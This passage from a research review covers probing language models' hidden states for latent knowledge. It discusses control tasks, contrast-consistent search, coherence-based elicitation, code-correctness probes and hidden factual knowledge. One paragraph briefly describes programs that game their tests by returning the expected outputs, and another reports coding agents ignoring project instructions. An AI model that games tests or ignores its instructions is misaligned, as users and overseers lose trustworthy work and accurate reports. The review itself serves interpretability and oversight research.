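A linear probe reached 97.2 per cent accuracy on the real task and 71.2 on the control, for a selectivity (the difference between the two) of 26.0. A small neural network reached 97.3 and 92.8, for a selectivity of 4.5. The network's extra 0.1 points on the real task are poor evidence about ELMo, because the network could learn almost any labelling of words. With the linear probe, ELMo's first layer gave slightly better accuracy than the second, 97.2 against 96.6 per cent, but the second was more selective, 31.4 against 26.0.

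*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether success on a random task always comes from the probe alone. Its own method scored 74.48 per cent on such a task, which would make it the least selective of the probes compared, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. Control tasks are also hard to apply to code, because whole programs seldom repeat the way words do. A rough equivalent would give each programming task a random label, train a probe on some of each task's programs, and test whether it assigns the same label to the rest.

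If correct programs in a dataset tend to be shorter, a probe that reads length can score well on the real labels and badly on random ones, and so look highly selective. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, takes high selectivity to show that the representation "genuinely encodes" the property, which is too strong a conclusion for correctness.

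To test whether a probe relies only on surface features of the text, researchers compare it with a surface baseline, a second predictor trained only on visible features such as length, format or which words occur. *Structured but Silent* (2026) trained probes to predict what kind of capability a request calls for. On the main test, the probe on Llama 3.1 8B was 94.0 per cent accurate. A classifier trained only on short word sequences reached 86.0 per cent, so most of the probe's accuracy required no access to the model. On 220 requests with misleading wording, the probe's accuracy fell to 60.5 per cent and the classifier's to 35.9 per cent. The probe had therefore picked up something beyond those surface cues, though wording still affected it a good deal.

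A surface baseline covers only the features that someone thought to include. Kumaran and colleagues added a different check by probing a position where the information could not yet exist. Their probe for whether a model would later accept its own answer worked well at the line break just after the answer. At the third token of the question, before the model had read the answer, the probe did no better than the best prediction from the model's outputs. To test whether knowledge is latent, researchers also need to compare the probe with a measure of the output, such as the margin between the model's scores for YES and NO.

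### Why a good score is not enough

A powerful probe can compute much of the answer itself instead of reading it from the hidden states, as the largest probe in Jin and Rinard's robot experiment seems to have done. Hewitt and Liang point out that if a representation preserves its whole input, a powerful enough probe with enough data can learn any task from it. This is the main reason to prefer linear probes, which can compute little themselves.

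A linear probe can pass every control and still be detecting a feature that only accompanies correctness, such as whether the code looks professionally written, because each control excludes only some of these features. Concluding that the model holds the concept of correctness would also require the same direction to respond to different kinds of error, such as a wrong loop boundary, a missing case and a misread instruction, in line with Herrmann and Levinstein's uniformity requirement.

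To test whether a model uses the pattern a probe finds in its hidden states, Zou and colleagues propose changing the pattern to see whether behaviour changes accordingly, removing it to see whether performance drops, and restoring it to see whether performance recovers.

### Contrast-consistent search

The methods above depend on labels, at least to decide which end of a direction means "correct", which seriously limits them when no one can tell which programs are right. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to replace the labels with the logical fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true.

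Contrast-consistent search (CCS) turns each yes–no question into two texts. "Are cats mammals?" becomes x⁺, which ends in "Yes", and x⁻, which ends in "No". CCS takes the model's hidden state for each text, then subtracts the average "Yes" state from every "Yes" state and the average "No" state from every "No" state. Without this step, a probe could satisfy the method's requirements just by detecting the last word.

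The probe has the same form as logistic regression and gives each text a probability p of being true. For each question, training minimises the sum of two terms:

consistency = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]²

confidence = [the smaller of p(x⁺) and p(x⁻)]²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that always outputs 0.5 would meet this condition, so the second term penalises indecision. If p(x⁺) is 0.9 and p(x⁻) is 0.2, the terms are 0.01 and 0.04, for a loss of 0.05. If both are 0.5, the terms are 0 and 0.25. The second term is also insufficient alone, because a probe that gave every text a probability of 0 would minimise it. To answer a question, CCS averages p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻) and chooses "Yes" if the result is above 0.5.

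The loss does not determine whether a high value means true or false. In their tests, Burns, Ye and colleagues tried both readings and kept the more accurate one, which uses a small amount of label information. They also describe a way to choose between the readings without labels, by using statements joined with "and".

"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" reports tests of contrast-consistent search (CCS) on six models and ten datasets, which covered topics, film reviews, common sense and reading comprehension. CCS averaged 71.2 per cent accuracy across five of the models, excluding one that had been trained on most of the datasets. Asking the models directly gave 67.2 per cent after a correction for bias towards one answer, and logistic regression with labels gave 83.7 per cent. GPT-J was the only one of the six trained simply to predict the next token,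 and its accuracy was 61.7 per cent with CCS, 56.0 per cent when asked directly and 78.1 per cent with logistic regression. The logistic regression results show that the hidden states held much more usable information than CCS found.

When the researchers began the prompt with incorrectly answered questions, the accuracy of one model's stated answers (UnifiedQA) fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while that of CCS rose slightly from 82.1 to 83.8. The model seems to know more than its answers show, but correctly answered questions had a similar effect on the models, so the added questions may have lowered accuracy because they were unfamiliar rather than because their answers were wrong.

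### The objection that any feature will do

CCS assumes that few features other than truth behave consistently under negation. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes–no feature of the questions can satisfy its loss perfectly. Let f(q) be 1 if question q has the feature and 0 if it does not. The feature could be anything, such as having an even number of letters. Now take a probe with

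p(x⁺) = f(q) and p(x⁻) = 1 − f(q)

The consistency term is [f(q) − (1 − (1 − f(q)))]² = [f(q) − f(q)]² = 0. Because f(q) is either 0 or 1, one of the two probabilities is 0, so the confidence term is 0 too. The probe has the lowest possible loss, and its answer to each question is f(q).

The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that CCS will find them. A linear probe may be unable to express a given feature, and the solution that training reaches depends on the prompt, the model and the starting point. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. They gave it film reviews to classify as positive or negative, and ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed" at random. The accuracy of the unsupervised methods on the reviews fell to 50 per cent. Many of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting values, instead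 identified the added word perfectly.

Farquhar and colleagues then replaced the random words with the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Logistic regression with labels still worked well throughout, so the hidden states still contained the information about the reviews, but something else was more prominent. They add that the probes may have detected only whether the word in Alice's opinion matched the word at the end of the prompt, rather than the opinion itself.

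In the same experiments, CCS and the principal-component method agreed more often than two independent methods of the same accuracy would. The principal-component method does not use consistency under negation, so the consistency loss seems to contribute little. In the original tests, a principal-component version averaged 70.1 per cent accuracy, slightly below CCS.

For code, the consistency loss cannot distinguish "correct" from "an engineer would approve of this". Probes trained on an engineer's labels have the same problem. Farquhar and colleagues expect later methods to have it too, because the simulated beliefs of other people can satisfy any consistency requirement that knowledge satisfies.

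### Unsupervised methods since 2023

Some researchers have tried to fix CCS. In *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) sort the pairs of hidden states into clusters, then subtract the averages within each cluster so that a prominent distraction such as "Banana" has less influence. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) calculates many directions instead of searching for one, and scores each by how consistently it separates the pairs. This can reveal several competing features, but someone still has to work out which one represents truth.

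Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, took a different approach, called internal coherence maximization (ICM). It searches for a set of labels that the pretrained model finds easy to predict from one another:

score = α × (sum of log P(label of item i, given item i and all the other labelled items)) − (number of contradictions)

The constant α sets the balance between the two parts. The search typically starts with eight random labels. It then picks an item, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labels, and fixes any contradictions, such as two different answers to one question both marked true. It keeps the change if the score rises, and occasionally if the score falls. The researchers then train the model on the final labels.

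The experiments used solutions to school mathematics problems (GSM8K), answers to questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), and pairs of chatbot replies, where the task is to choose the better one (Alpaca). The figures give accuracy as a percentage. The comparison labels were accurate reference labels for GSM8K and TruthfulQA, and single human judgements for Alpaca.

| Dataset | CCS | Training on ICM labels | Training on comparison labels |
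|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 67.0 | 77.0 | 78.1 |
| TruthfulQA | 63.0 | 90.9 | 92.0 |
| Alpaca | 53.0 | 68.0 | 65.5 |

Labels with the same accuracy but randomly placed mistakes worked worse, so accuracy alone doesn't explain the result. The comparison with CCS is uneven, however, because CCS fits a small probe while ICM retrains the model. ICM also uses output probabilities rather than hidden states, so what it recovers was already available in the output, given enough well-chosen examples in the prompt.

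Wen and colleagues argue that mutual predictability answers Farquhar and colleagues' objection, because an arbitrary feature would not make the labels easy to predict from one another. But when they made up a preference for poems that mention the sun and asked for the better poem, ICM did no better than guessing. ICM finds the concept that the model associates with the prompt, which may not be the one the researchers want. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) used ICM to predict the opinions of people from particular countries or groups, and on one survey dataset it did about as well as true labels (71.7 against 71.2 per cent). Coherence can therefore bring out what a group believes as readily as what is true.

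*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of when coherence-based methods work. Coherence favours labels to which the pretrained model already assigns high probability, so it helps when the model's probabilities closely approximate the process that produced the data. Simpler methods can use the same probabilities. *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, 2026) compares ICM with several of them. In one, the model labels some examples, those labels go into its next prompt, and the cycle repeats. This produces labels about as accurate as ICM's with much less computation.

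Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested that method alongside CCS, principal components and probes trained on easier tasks. When the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of two mathematics solutions, most methods lost more than ten percentage points. When the prompt asked whether political statements were factually correct, nearly all methods sorted the statements by political leaning instead.

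One of their tests resembles the search for rare faults in code. The methods had to rank safe sequences of computer commands above malicious ones, but 99 or 100 per cent of the training examples were safe. No method that learned from those examples without labels exceeded an AUC of 0.75. A probe trained only on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger reached 0.87 on Llama 3.1 70B, but only 0.67 on the 8B version. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures could go unnoticed, because people would use unsupervised methods mainly where they have no labels to check the results.

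## Do hidden states show whether code does what was asked?

To some extent they do. In several open models, researchers have found directions in the hidden states that pick out working programs more often than guessing does, sometimes far more often. These directions may track correctness, or they may track something else that differs between the programs, such as who wrote them. The studies also label programs by their test results, and a program can pass its tests without doing everything the user asked.

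### One correct program among three failures

Ribeiro, Devanbu and colleagues, whose work supplied the odd-elements example, turned two benchmarks into multiple-choice questions. Each question pairs a programming task with four programs, only one of which passes the tests. The correct program is always the benchmark's reference solution, and the three failing programs were written by language models.

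Three small models each made ten attempts at every HumanEval task, which gave 151 tasks with at least three failing programs. BigCodeBench has 1,140 harder tasks, so the researchers used existing attempts by three much larger models (Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash) and kept the 457 tasks that all three had failed.

They then tested four other models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, trained to follow instructions. Mistral is a general-purpose model, while Qwen2.5-Coder, OpenCoder and CodeLlama specialise in code. For each model, they used the principal-component method to fit a direction on 10 per cent of the tasks, chose the layer on another 10 per cent and tested the direction on the remaining 80 per cent. They did this ten times with different splits. On BigCodeBench, each direction came from only 46 pairs of programs.

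The researchers compared the direction with three scores based on the model's output. Likelihood is the average log-probability of the program's tokens. Stated confidence is the model's rating of the program's correctness on a seven-level scale from "Very low" to "Very high". The true/false score is the probability the model gave to "True" when asked whether the program was correct. The table shows selection accuracy in per cent, where guessing would give 25.

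| Benchmark | Model | Likelihood | Stated confidence | True/false | Hidden-state direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench | Mistral | 5.7 | 28.9 | 23.7 | 51.1 |
| BigCodeBench | Qwen | 5.0 | 38.0 | 41.1 | 54.4 |
| BigCodeBench | CodeLlama | 4.8 | 24.7 | 23.7 | 50.3 |
| BigCodeBench | OpenCoder | 6.4 | 24.5 | 27.3 | 56.3 |
| HumanEval | Mistral | 21.3 | 40.6 | 15.3 | 49.3 |
| HumanEval | Qwen | 36.8 | 7.0 | 6.7 | 60.7 |
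| HumanEval | CodeLlama | 21.3 | 28.9 | 26.5 | 41.4 |
| HumanEval | OpenCoder | 36.5 | 31.0 | 9.9 | 44.0 |

The direction did best in every row. On BigCodeBench it found the correct program about twice as often as guessing would. Its lead over likelihood was much larger, but likelihood was right only 5 or 6 per cent of the time, while a score unrelated to correctness would be right about 25 per cent of the time. The models therefore nearly always rated a failed attempt as more likely than the reference solution, which suggests that the two kinds of program differ in some general way besides correctness.

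Directions fitted on other data did worse on BigCodeBench. Ribeiro, Devanbu and colleagues fitted some on MBPP+, a collection of easy Python problems, by pairing reference solutions with failed attempts by GPT-4. These directions scored between 25.8 and 47.8 per cent. Directions fitted on a synthetic set of 20 tasks, for which a Llama model had written both the correct and the incorrect programs, scored between 12.2 and 33.0 per cent. On HumanEval, however, one direction from the synthetic set reached 63.0 per cent with Qwen, better than the direction fitted on HumanEval itself.

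### Ranking a model's own programs

A programmer using such a method would normally choose among several programs from one model. To imitate this, Ribeiro, Devanbu and colleagues had each model write ten programs for every test task and ranked them along the direction. The next table shows the percentage of tasks for which the top-ranked program passed the tests.

| Benchmark | Model | Random choice | Likelihood | Direction from the same benchmark | Direction from synthetic tasks |
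|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | Mistral | 38.0 | 33.9 | 41.3 | 41.3 |
| HumanEval | Qwen | 64.5 | 80.2 | 85.1 | 85.1 |
| HumanEval | CodeLlama | 35.5 | 39.7 | 35.5 | 31.4 |
| HumanEval | OpenCoder | 76.9 | 76.0 | 63.6 | 80.2 |
| BigCodeBench | Mistral | 3.5 | 3.0 | 1.4 | 5.7 |
| BigCodeBench | Qwen | 5.7 | 5.2 | 4.9 | 5.2 |
| BigCodeBench | CodeLlama | 1.6 | 2.7 | 0.8 | 2.7 |
| BigCodeBench | OpenCoder | 7.6 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 8.4 |

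The BigCodeBench figures are low because three much larger models had all failed these tasks. With so few successes, small differences mean little. For Mistral, 1.4 per cent is 5 tasks out of 367 and 3.5 per cent is 13. But the direction from the same benchmark, which had done so well on the multiple-choice questions, did worse than random choice for all four models. Selecting programs with it yielded 51 working ones across the four models, compared with 68 for random choice. On HumanEval, it improved results greatly for Qwen and slightly for Mistral, made no difference for CodeLlama and worsened them for OpenCoder.

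The paper's headline gains use a different comparison. Its main baseline is a single attempt at a low temperature, which keeps the model close to its most probable tokens. The ten ranked programs were generated at a higher temperature, which makes them more varied and often worse. Qwen's single attempt on HumanEval had a pass rate of 85.1 per cent, so ranking ten programs along the direction only brought it back to that level. On BigCodeBench, OpenCoder's single attempt had a pass rate of 11.4 per cent, which is better than any of its top-ranked programs.

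The gains are larger when the method can submit several programs. Mistral's single attempt solved 34.7 per cent of the HumanEval tasks, while at least one of its five highest-ranked programs was correct on 64.5 per cent. That is close to the maximum possible, since at least one of the ten programs worked on 67.8 per cent of tasks. Much of this gain comes from having five tries instead of one. On BigCodeBench, the best variant's reported average improvement over the single attempt was 51.1 per cent, but random selection also improved on the single attempt by 32.5 per cent.

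Ribeiro, Devanbu and colleagues also compared their method with RankEF, a separate model for ranking programs that was trained using the results of running them. The direction did about as well or better in most settings, though few of the differences were statistically significant. Fitting a direction took less than four seconds on average, while reproducing RankEF took 172 hours of computing.

### 576 ways to find a direction

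The December 2025 results came from one setup. In an August 2026 follow-up, Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether other setups would give the same results. They varied the method (principal component or mean difference), the hidden state (the last token's or an average over the program), the prompt wording during fitting and during testing, and the source of the fitting data. With four models and two benchmarks, this made 576 combinations.

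Even the original method scored lower in the new experiments, at 39.6 to 42.7 per cent on BigCodeBench, compared with 50 to 56 per cent before. The researchers had first checked that they could reproduce the published numbers. They then changed how they assembled the prompts, using the models' chat format instead of plain text for some of them, which may well account for the drop.

Other recipes did much better. One used a prompt containing only the task and the code, averaged the hidden states over the program, and used the mean difference. Its selection accuracy across the four models was 71 to 77 per cent on BigCodeBench, but only 50 to 64 per cent on HumanEval. Using the last token's hidden state instead of the average raised accuracy on HumanEval to between 65 and 75 per cent, but lowered it on BigCodeBench to between 48 and 54 per cent. No recipe was best on both benchmarks, and on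 HumanEval the best one also depended on the model.

The mean difference generally beat the principal component on both benchmarks, and the choice between them was the only one whose better setting never reversed. This is useful for building such a tool, but it does not show that the mean difference is a purer measure of correctness, since it also picks up incidental differences between the two kinds of program.

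The source of the fitting data mattered most on BigCodeBench. Averaged over the recipes, accuracy there was 52 per cent for directions fitted on BigCodeBench, 35 per cent for those fitted on MBPP+ and 22 per cent, no better than guessing, for those fitted on the synthetic tasks. The corresponding averages on HumanEval were 50, 43 and 42 per cent. If the models had one strong and general representation of correctness, and these methods had found it, the drop on BigCodeBench should have been smaller.

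### Programs that differ by one fault

A reference solution and a failed attempt usually differ in many ways at once. Ribeiro and colleagues tried to remove the irrelevant differences by making faulty programs out of correct ones:

1. They took a reference solution and applied one of 20 kinds of small edit, such as replacing a plus with a minus, changing a constant or deleting a statement.
2. They ran the edited program, called a mutant, and kept it only if it failed the benchmark's tests. This left 27,928 mutants for BigCodeBench and 4,566 for HumanEval.
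3. They fitted a direction on pairs consisting of a reference solution and a mutant of it.
4. They tested the direction on mutants of other tasks, and then on the original multiple-choice questions.

Such an edit makes changes like the fault in `add_up`, a 1 in place of a 0. A mutant keeps the original's variable names, layout and general approach, so one would expect these pairs to yield a cleaner correctness direction.

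On BigCodeBench, the new direction separated held-out mutants from their originals with 83.3 per cent accuracy. On the multiple-choice questions, its accuracy was only 19.6 per cent, worse than guessing, while directions fitted in the usual way averaged 56.7 per cent. The difference was much smaller on HumanEval, where the new direction reached 71.6 per cent on held-out mutants and 47.6 per cent on the multiple-choice questions, compared with 52.8 per cent for the usual fit.

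Part of the failure on BigCodeBench came from choosing the wrong layer. The layer that best separates mutants is often not the one that best ranks independent attempts. Choosing the layer using multiple-choice questions raised accuracy from 19.6 to 32.9 per cent. The direction was also worse, since even the best layer gave only 36.8 per cent, compared with 61.6 per cent for the usual fit.

Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that distinguishing a program from a damaged copy is a different ability from judging independently written programs. An independently written program may fail because it uses the wrong algorithm or because its writer misunderstood the task, and a small edit to working code resembles neither kind of failure. The researchers also acknowledge that some of their damaged copies may contain mistakes that no person or model would make.

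The 83.3 per cent is still good evidence that hidden states respond to small faults when the rest of the program stays the same. It is weaker evidence that they represent these faults as errors. About 31 per cent of the BigCodeBench mutants have a statement deleted, which makes them shorter. Other edits leave code that few people would write, such as `if True`. A direction that tracks how unusual code looks, rather than whether it is correct, could separate many of these pairs.

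### Correctness or authorship?

The pairs usually used to fit a direction each contain a correct reference solution and a failing program written by a language model. A direction that separated reference solutions from model-written code would therefore fit the labels perfectly, even if it had nothing to do with correctness. Neither paper tests this explanation directly, so what follows is an inference from their results.

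Several results are consistent with the idea that the direction fitted on BigCodeBench detects who wrote the code. Choosing by likelihood did far worse than guessing on that benchmark, so reference solutions and model-written attempts differ in how predictable they are to a language model. When the same model wrote every candidate, authorship could no longer help, and the direction did no better than random choice.

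Directions fitted on the synthetic tasks showed the opposite pattern. They were poor at picking out BigCodeBench's reference solutions, but they beat random choice for three of the four models when used to rank each model's own programs for the same benchmark. One model had written both the correct and the incorrect programs in the synthetic tasks, so the directions could not separate them by author. Ribeiro, Devanbu and colleagues suggest that where the candidate programs came from may partly explain why the two experiments had different results.

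The mutant results are also consistent with the authorship explanation. A mutant has the same author as its original apart from one edit, so the mutant direction cannot have learned authorship from the pairs it was fitted on. On BigCodeBench, this direction failed to pick out the reference solutions.

Other results count against the explanation. On HumanEval, selecting programs with the mutant direction picked the reference solution 47.6 per cent of the time, nearly twice the rate expected from guessing, even though the direction was fitted on data with no authorship cue. When the direction fitted on HumanEval was used to choose among Qwen's own programs, the success rate was 85.1 per cent, compared with 64.5 per cent for random choice.

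In another experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues had a large Qwen model rewrite the mutants, for instance by renaming variables, and kept only the rewrites that failed in the same way as before. They added these to the fitting pairs as further incorrect programs. This restored an authorship cue, because a model had reworked some of the incorrect programs and none of the correct ones. Accuracy on BigCodeBench's multiple-choice questions stayed at 19.0 per cent, though it should have risen if authorship were all that mattered. However, a light rewrite of a reference solution may still look more like the reference than like a model's own attempt, so this test could have missed an effect of authorship.

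Authorship, or a related difference in style, probably explains a good part of the selection accuracy on BigCodeBench. The HumanEval results are harder to explain that way, so they are better evidence that the hidden states contain information about correctness itself.

The obvious remedy is to fit and test a classifier on programs from a single model. *Correctness Assessment of Code Generated by Large Language Models Using Internal Representations* (Bui, Vu and colleagues, 2025) did this before either of the other studies. Five code models, with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters, each wrote ten solutions to every task in HumanEval, MBPP (500 short problems) and DevEval (1,825 tasks that involve completing a function inside a larger project). The researchers ran the tests to label each solution, then trained a classifier to predict the label from the hidden states the model computed while writing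 the solution.

On the standalone problems, the classifier was up to twice as accurate as methods that needed no training. It also beat CodeBERT and CodeT5+, two smaller models trained to classify the text of the programs, by up to 20 per cent. On the DevEval tasks, its F1 score was up to three times that of other methods. F1 combines the share of flagged items that are right with the share of relevant items that the classifier finds.

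The model under study wrote all the programs, so differences in authorship cannot explain these results. The comparison with text classifiers also suggests that the hidden states add information beyond the visible code. But "up to" figures describe the most favourable cases, and accuracy is a poor measure when most programs have the same label. The smallest model failed on 15,237 of its 17,329 DevEval solutions, so a classifier that called every program incorrect would be right 88 per cent of the time.

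Bui and colleagues also classified each program separately instead of comparing programs for the same task, so a classifier could gain accuracy by recognising which tasks are hard.

### Agents that edit real software

Silva and colleagues recorded 22,714 runs by coding agents, which read files, changed code and ran tests. The agents used two models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Laguna-XS.2, on 1,231 tasks from real software projects. The median run had 52 steps and two edits. After every edit, the researchers saved the software and ran the benchmark's tests on it. They labeled every hidden state up to the next edit with the result.

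They trained linear probes to predict four properties of the current version:

- whether the code parses or compiles
- whether it passes all the benchmark's tests
- whether it fails fewer tests than at the start
- whether it breaks a test that used to pass

Probes predicted whether code passed all the tests with an AUC of 0.83 for the Qwen model and 0.73 for Laguna, on both benchmarks. The middle layers gave the best results. Probes trained on one benchmark still worked on the other, with AUCs of 0.77 to 0.78 for Qwen and 0.65 to 0.67 for Laguna. No task appeared in both the training and test data, and probes trained on shuffled labels had an AUC of 0.50, no better than chance.

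These controls do not address the simplest alternative explanation, which is that the probes detect test results the model has already read. An agent runs tests as it works, and their output becomes part of the text it reads. If an earlier log lists three failures, a hidden state can carry that information without the model having judged any code. The agent's own comments, such as a remark that everything now passes, would help a probe in the same way. The agent's tests may differ from those that decide the label, but the results will often agree. Silva and colleagues did not compare their probes with a classifier that reads the text of the run, and they did not separate hidden states before a test run from those after it.

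A probe could also score better by detecting how far the run has progressed. The starting software fails the benchmark's tests, so every hidden state before the first edit is labeled as failing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 of 100 recorded hidden states come before the first edit, and that 25 of the other 50 belong to versions that pass. A probe that detects only whether the agent has edited anything ranks each passing state above the 50 early ones and level with the 25 later failures. Counting ties as half, its AUC is (50 + 12.5)/75, or 0.83. The real proportions will differ, but a probe can reach an AUC this high without detecting whether an edit is right.

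The results for code that parses point to another shortcut. On SWE-Bench-Pro, the benchmark with several programming languages, probes on the first layer already had AUCs of 0.76 and 0.73. The first layer does little processing, so these probes may mostly have detected which language the code was in, with code in some languages failing to compile more often than in others.

Silva and colleagues trained further probes on Laguna's hidden states to predict whether the software would pass its tests a given number of steps later. On the two benchmarks, the AUC fell from about 0.77 and 0.82 for the current version to about 0.55 and 0.65 for the version 25 steps ahead. Beyond that, it levelled off slightly above 0.5 up to 50 steps ahead. The researchers call this predictive range the agent's "latent programming horizon" and take it as a sign that the agent represents programs it has not yet written.

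These results may not be evidence of planning. Runs average 3.5 edits, so the code often stays the same for many steps, and a prediction about a version several steps ahead is often a prediction about the current one. A probe that recognised easy tasks would also produce the low plateau at long distances, because agents tend to complete those tasks successfully. Evidence of planning would require comparing runs on the same task that are equally far along and testing whether the probe can predict which is about to succeed.

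### Before any code exists

Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, trained a probe to predict whether Qwen3-4B's first attempt at a coding task would pass the tests. The probe's input was the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The model's first attempt passed on 40.1 per cent of 444 LiveCodeBench tasks. On held-out tasks, the probe predicted which attempts would pass with an AUC of 0.881.

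Models tend to fail more often on tasks with longer descriptions, and prompt length alone predicted failure with an AUC of 0.657. To remove the influence of length, Di Cicco fitted a straight line to predict each of the 2,560 numbers in the hidden state from prompt length, then subtracted the predictions. The AUC fell only to 0.842, so length accounts for a small part of the signal.

Task difficulty could account for much of the rest. The tasks ranged from easy to hard, and the model attempted each one only once, so the AUC only compares attempts at different tasks. The probe reads the hidden states before the model has written a program, so it can at most forecast whether the model will succeed. Kadavath and colleagues had already trained a model to make such forecasts.

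Hidden states contain information about how difficult a problem is. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (Lugoloobi and Russell, 2025) used problems from the programming contest site Codeforces, with difficulty ratings based on how people had performed on them. A linear probe on Llama 3.1 70B's hidden states, taken after the model had read the problem, ranked the problems much as the ratings did, with a rank correlation of 0.81 (1 would mean the same order). For the 8B version, the correlation was 0.76.

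Predicting from the prompt whether a model will solve a coding task may not require hidden states. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) also used probes to predict success on LiveCodeBench from the prompt, counting a task as solved if at least one of five attempts passed. They compared the probes with a simple classifier that uses only word frequencies in the task description.

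| Model | Probe on hidden states (AUC) | Word frequencies (AUC) | Prompt length (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.59 |

The word-count classifier performs nearly as well as the probe for two of the models and better for the third. Prompt length, the only surface feature Di Cicco controlled for, is a far weaker baseline. The models and exact tasks differ between the two studies, but a word-count classifier would probably have come much closer to Di Cicco's probe than length did.

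Such forecasts may still reflect more than general difficulty. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained a probe on gpt-oss-20b's results on competition mathematics problems that also had human difficulty ratings. The probe predicted the model's failures better than the human ratings did, so the model's hidden states held some information about which problems were hard for it in particular. The researchers did not repeat this comparison for code. The forecasts for gpt-oss-20b also got worse as the model reasoned for longer. On the mathematics benchmarks, the AUC fell from 0.78 to 0.64, while the share of problems solved rose from 86.6 to 92.0 per cent. The probe reads a hidden state from before the reasoning starts, which can't easily reflect what the model will work out later.

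The studies by Bui and colleagues and by Silva and colleagues also pooled programs from different tasks, so task difficulty may have raised their scores, as it did for self-judgement in Campos and colleagues' tests. The multiple-choice questions avoid the difficulty shortcut because all four programs attempt the same task, but they still allow the authorship shortcut. Ranking a model's own programs for one task avoids both shortcuts, and the results of that experiment were mixed.

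Di Cicco also asked whether the hidden states change in a characteristic way when a model repairs its own faulty program. In four further attempts, the model solved only 20 of the 266 tasks it had failed at first, which was too few to tell.

### Passing tests and following instructions

Burns and colleagues' claim is about whether code does what the user asked. Ribeiro, Devanbu and colleagues likewise define correctness as whether code meets the problem's specification, and they check it with tests. By their count, HumanEval averages 7.8 tests per task, BigCodeBench 5.6 and MBPP+ 3.1.

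A program can pass its tests without doing what was asked. The `add_up` task is to add the odd numbers at even positions, counting from zero, so the right answer for [3, 4, 5, 7] is 8. A program that adds every number at an even position also returns 8, and would count as correct if that list were the only test. A correct program can also fail a test that requires something the instructions left open, such as the exact wording of an error message. In either case, a probe trained on the test results learns from a wrong label.

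Many instructions also concern things that ordinary tests do not cover. A user may ask an agent to avoid new libraries, leave certain files alone or follow the project's naming rules. *Harness-IF* (2026), a benchmark for such instructions, breaks them into narrow rules on matters such as code style, workflow and tool use. The record of a run is used to check whether the agent obeyed each rule. The coding part of the benchmark scores 256 rules.

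Agents often break such rules. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) checks coding agents' contributions against the standing instructions that software projects leave for them in files. Where compliance could be measured, agents followed the instructions more often than not, but they followed some consistently and others almost never. Compliance depended on the type of instruction and on the agent.

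Both studies measure behaviour rather than hidden states, but they show how researchers could get labels for a probe. A good experiment would use pairs of programs written by the same model for the same task, where both pass the tests but only one follows a further instruction. Test results, authorship and difficulty would then be the same within each pair. A probe that could still identify the program that follows the instruction, even for kinds of instruction it was not trained on, would be much closer to what Burns and colleagues had in mind. Ribeiro, Devanbu and colleagues suggest that their method could be adapted to properties such as readability or adherence to new style guidelines, since it needs only a few examples, but they did not try this.

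Silva and colleagues' probe for broken tests goes slightly beyond the task itself. People who ask an agent to fix one fault rarely add that it should not break anything else, though they nearly always want this. The probe had an AUC of up to 0.79, but the same doubts about visible test output and progress through the run apply.

The difference between passing tests and following instructions matters most when a program exploits its tests, for example by returning the expected answers for the test inputs without solving the problem. Labels based on those tests would mark the program as correct. If such programs were common in the training data, a probe fitted on these labels could learn to classify them as correct, even if the model's hidden states also encoded that they don't do what the user asked.

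## Do models hold facts that they fail to state?

Small open models seem to hold some facts that their answers don't show, although the size of the gap depends heavily on how researchers measure it. Factual questions are easier to study than programs because the answers are only a few words long. Researchers can collect hundreds of candidate answers to a single question, nearly all from the same model, and check them against a database. Comparing answers to the same question also removes the effect of task difficulty, which complicated many of the results on code.

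### A definition of hidden knowledge

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define knowledge as the ability to rank answers. The one answer a model happens to give can depend on chance, so they consider all plausible answers to a question and measure how often a score puts a correct one above an incorrect one:

K = (correct–incorrect pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all correct–incorrect pairs)

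K is like an AUC for a single question, and it depends on the scoring method. External methods can use only the model's token probabilities, while internal methods can also use its hidden states. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal method has a higher average K on those facts than every external method, by a statistically significant margin.

One of their questions is which company produced the Volvo B58. The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. The table gives the scores of two correct and three incorrect answers from tests with Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. Likelihood is the probability that the model would write the answer. The verification score is the probability that the model gives to "correct" when asked whether a proposed answer is correct.

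| Answer | Correct? | Likelihood | Verification score | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |

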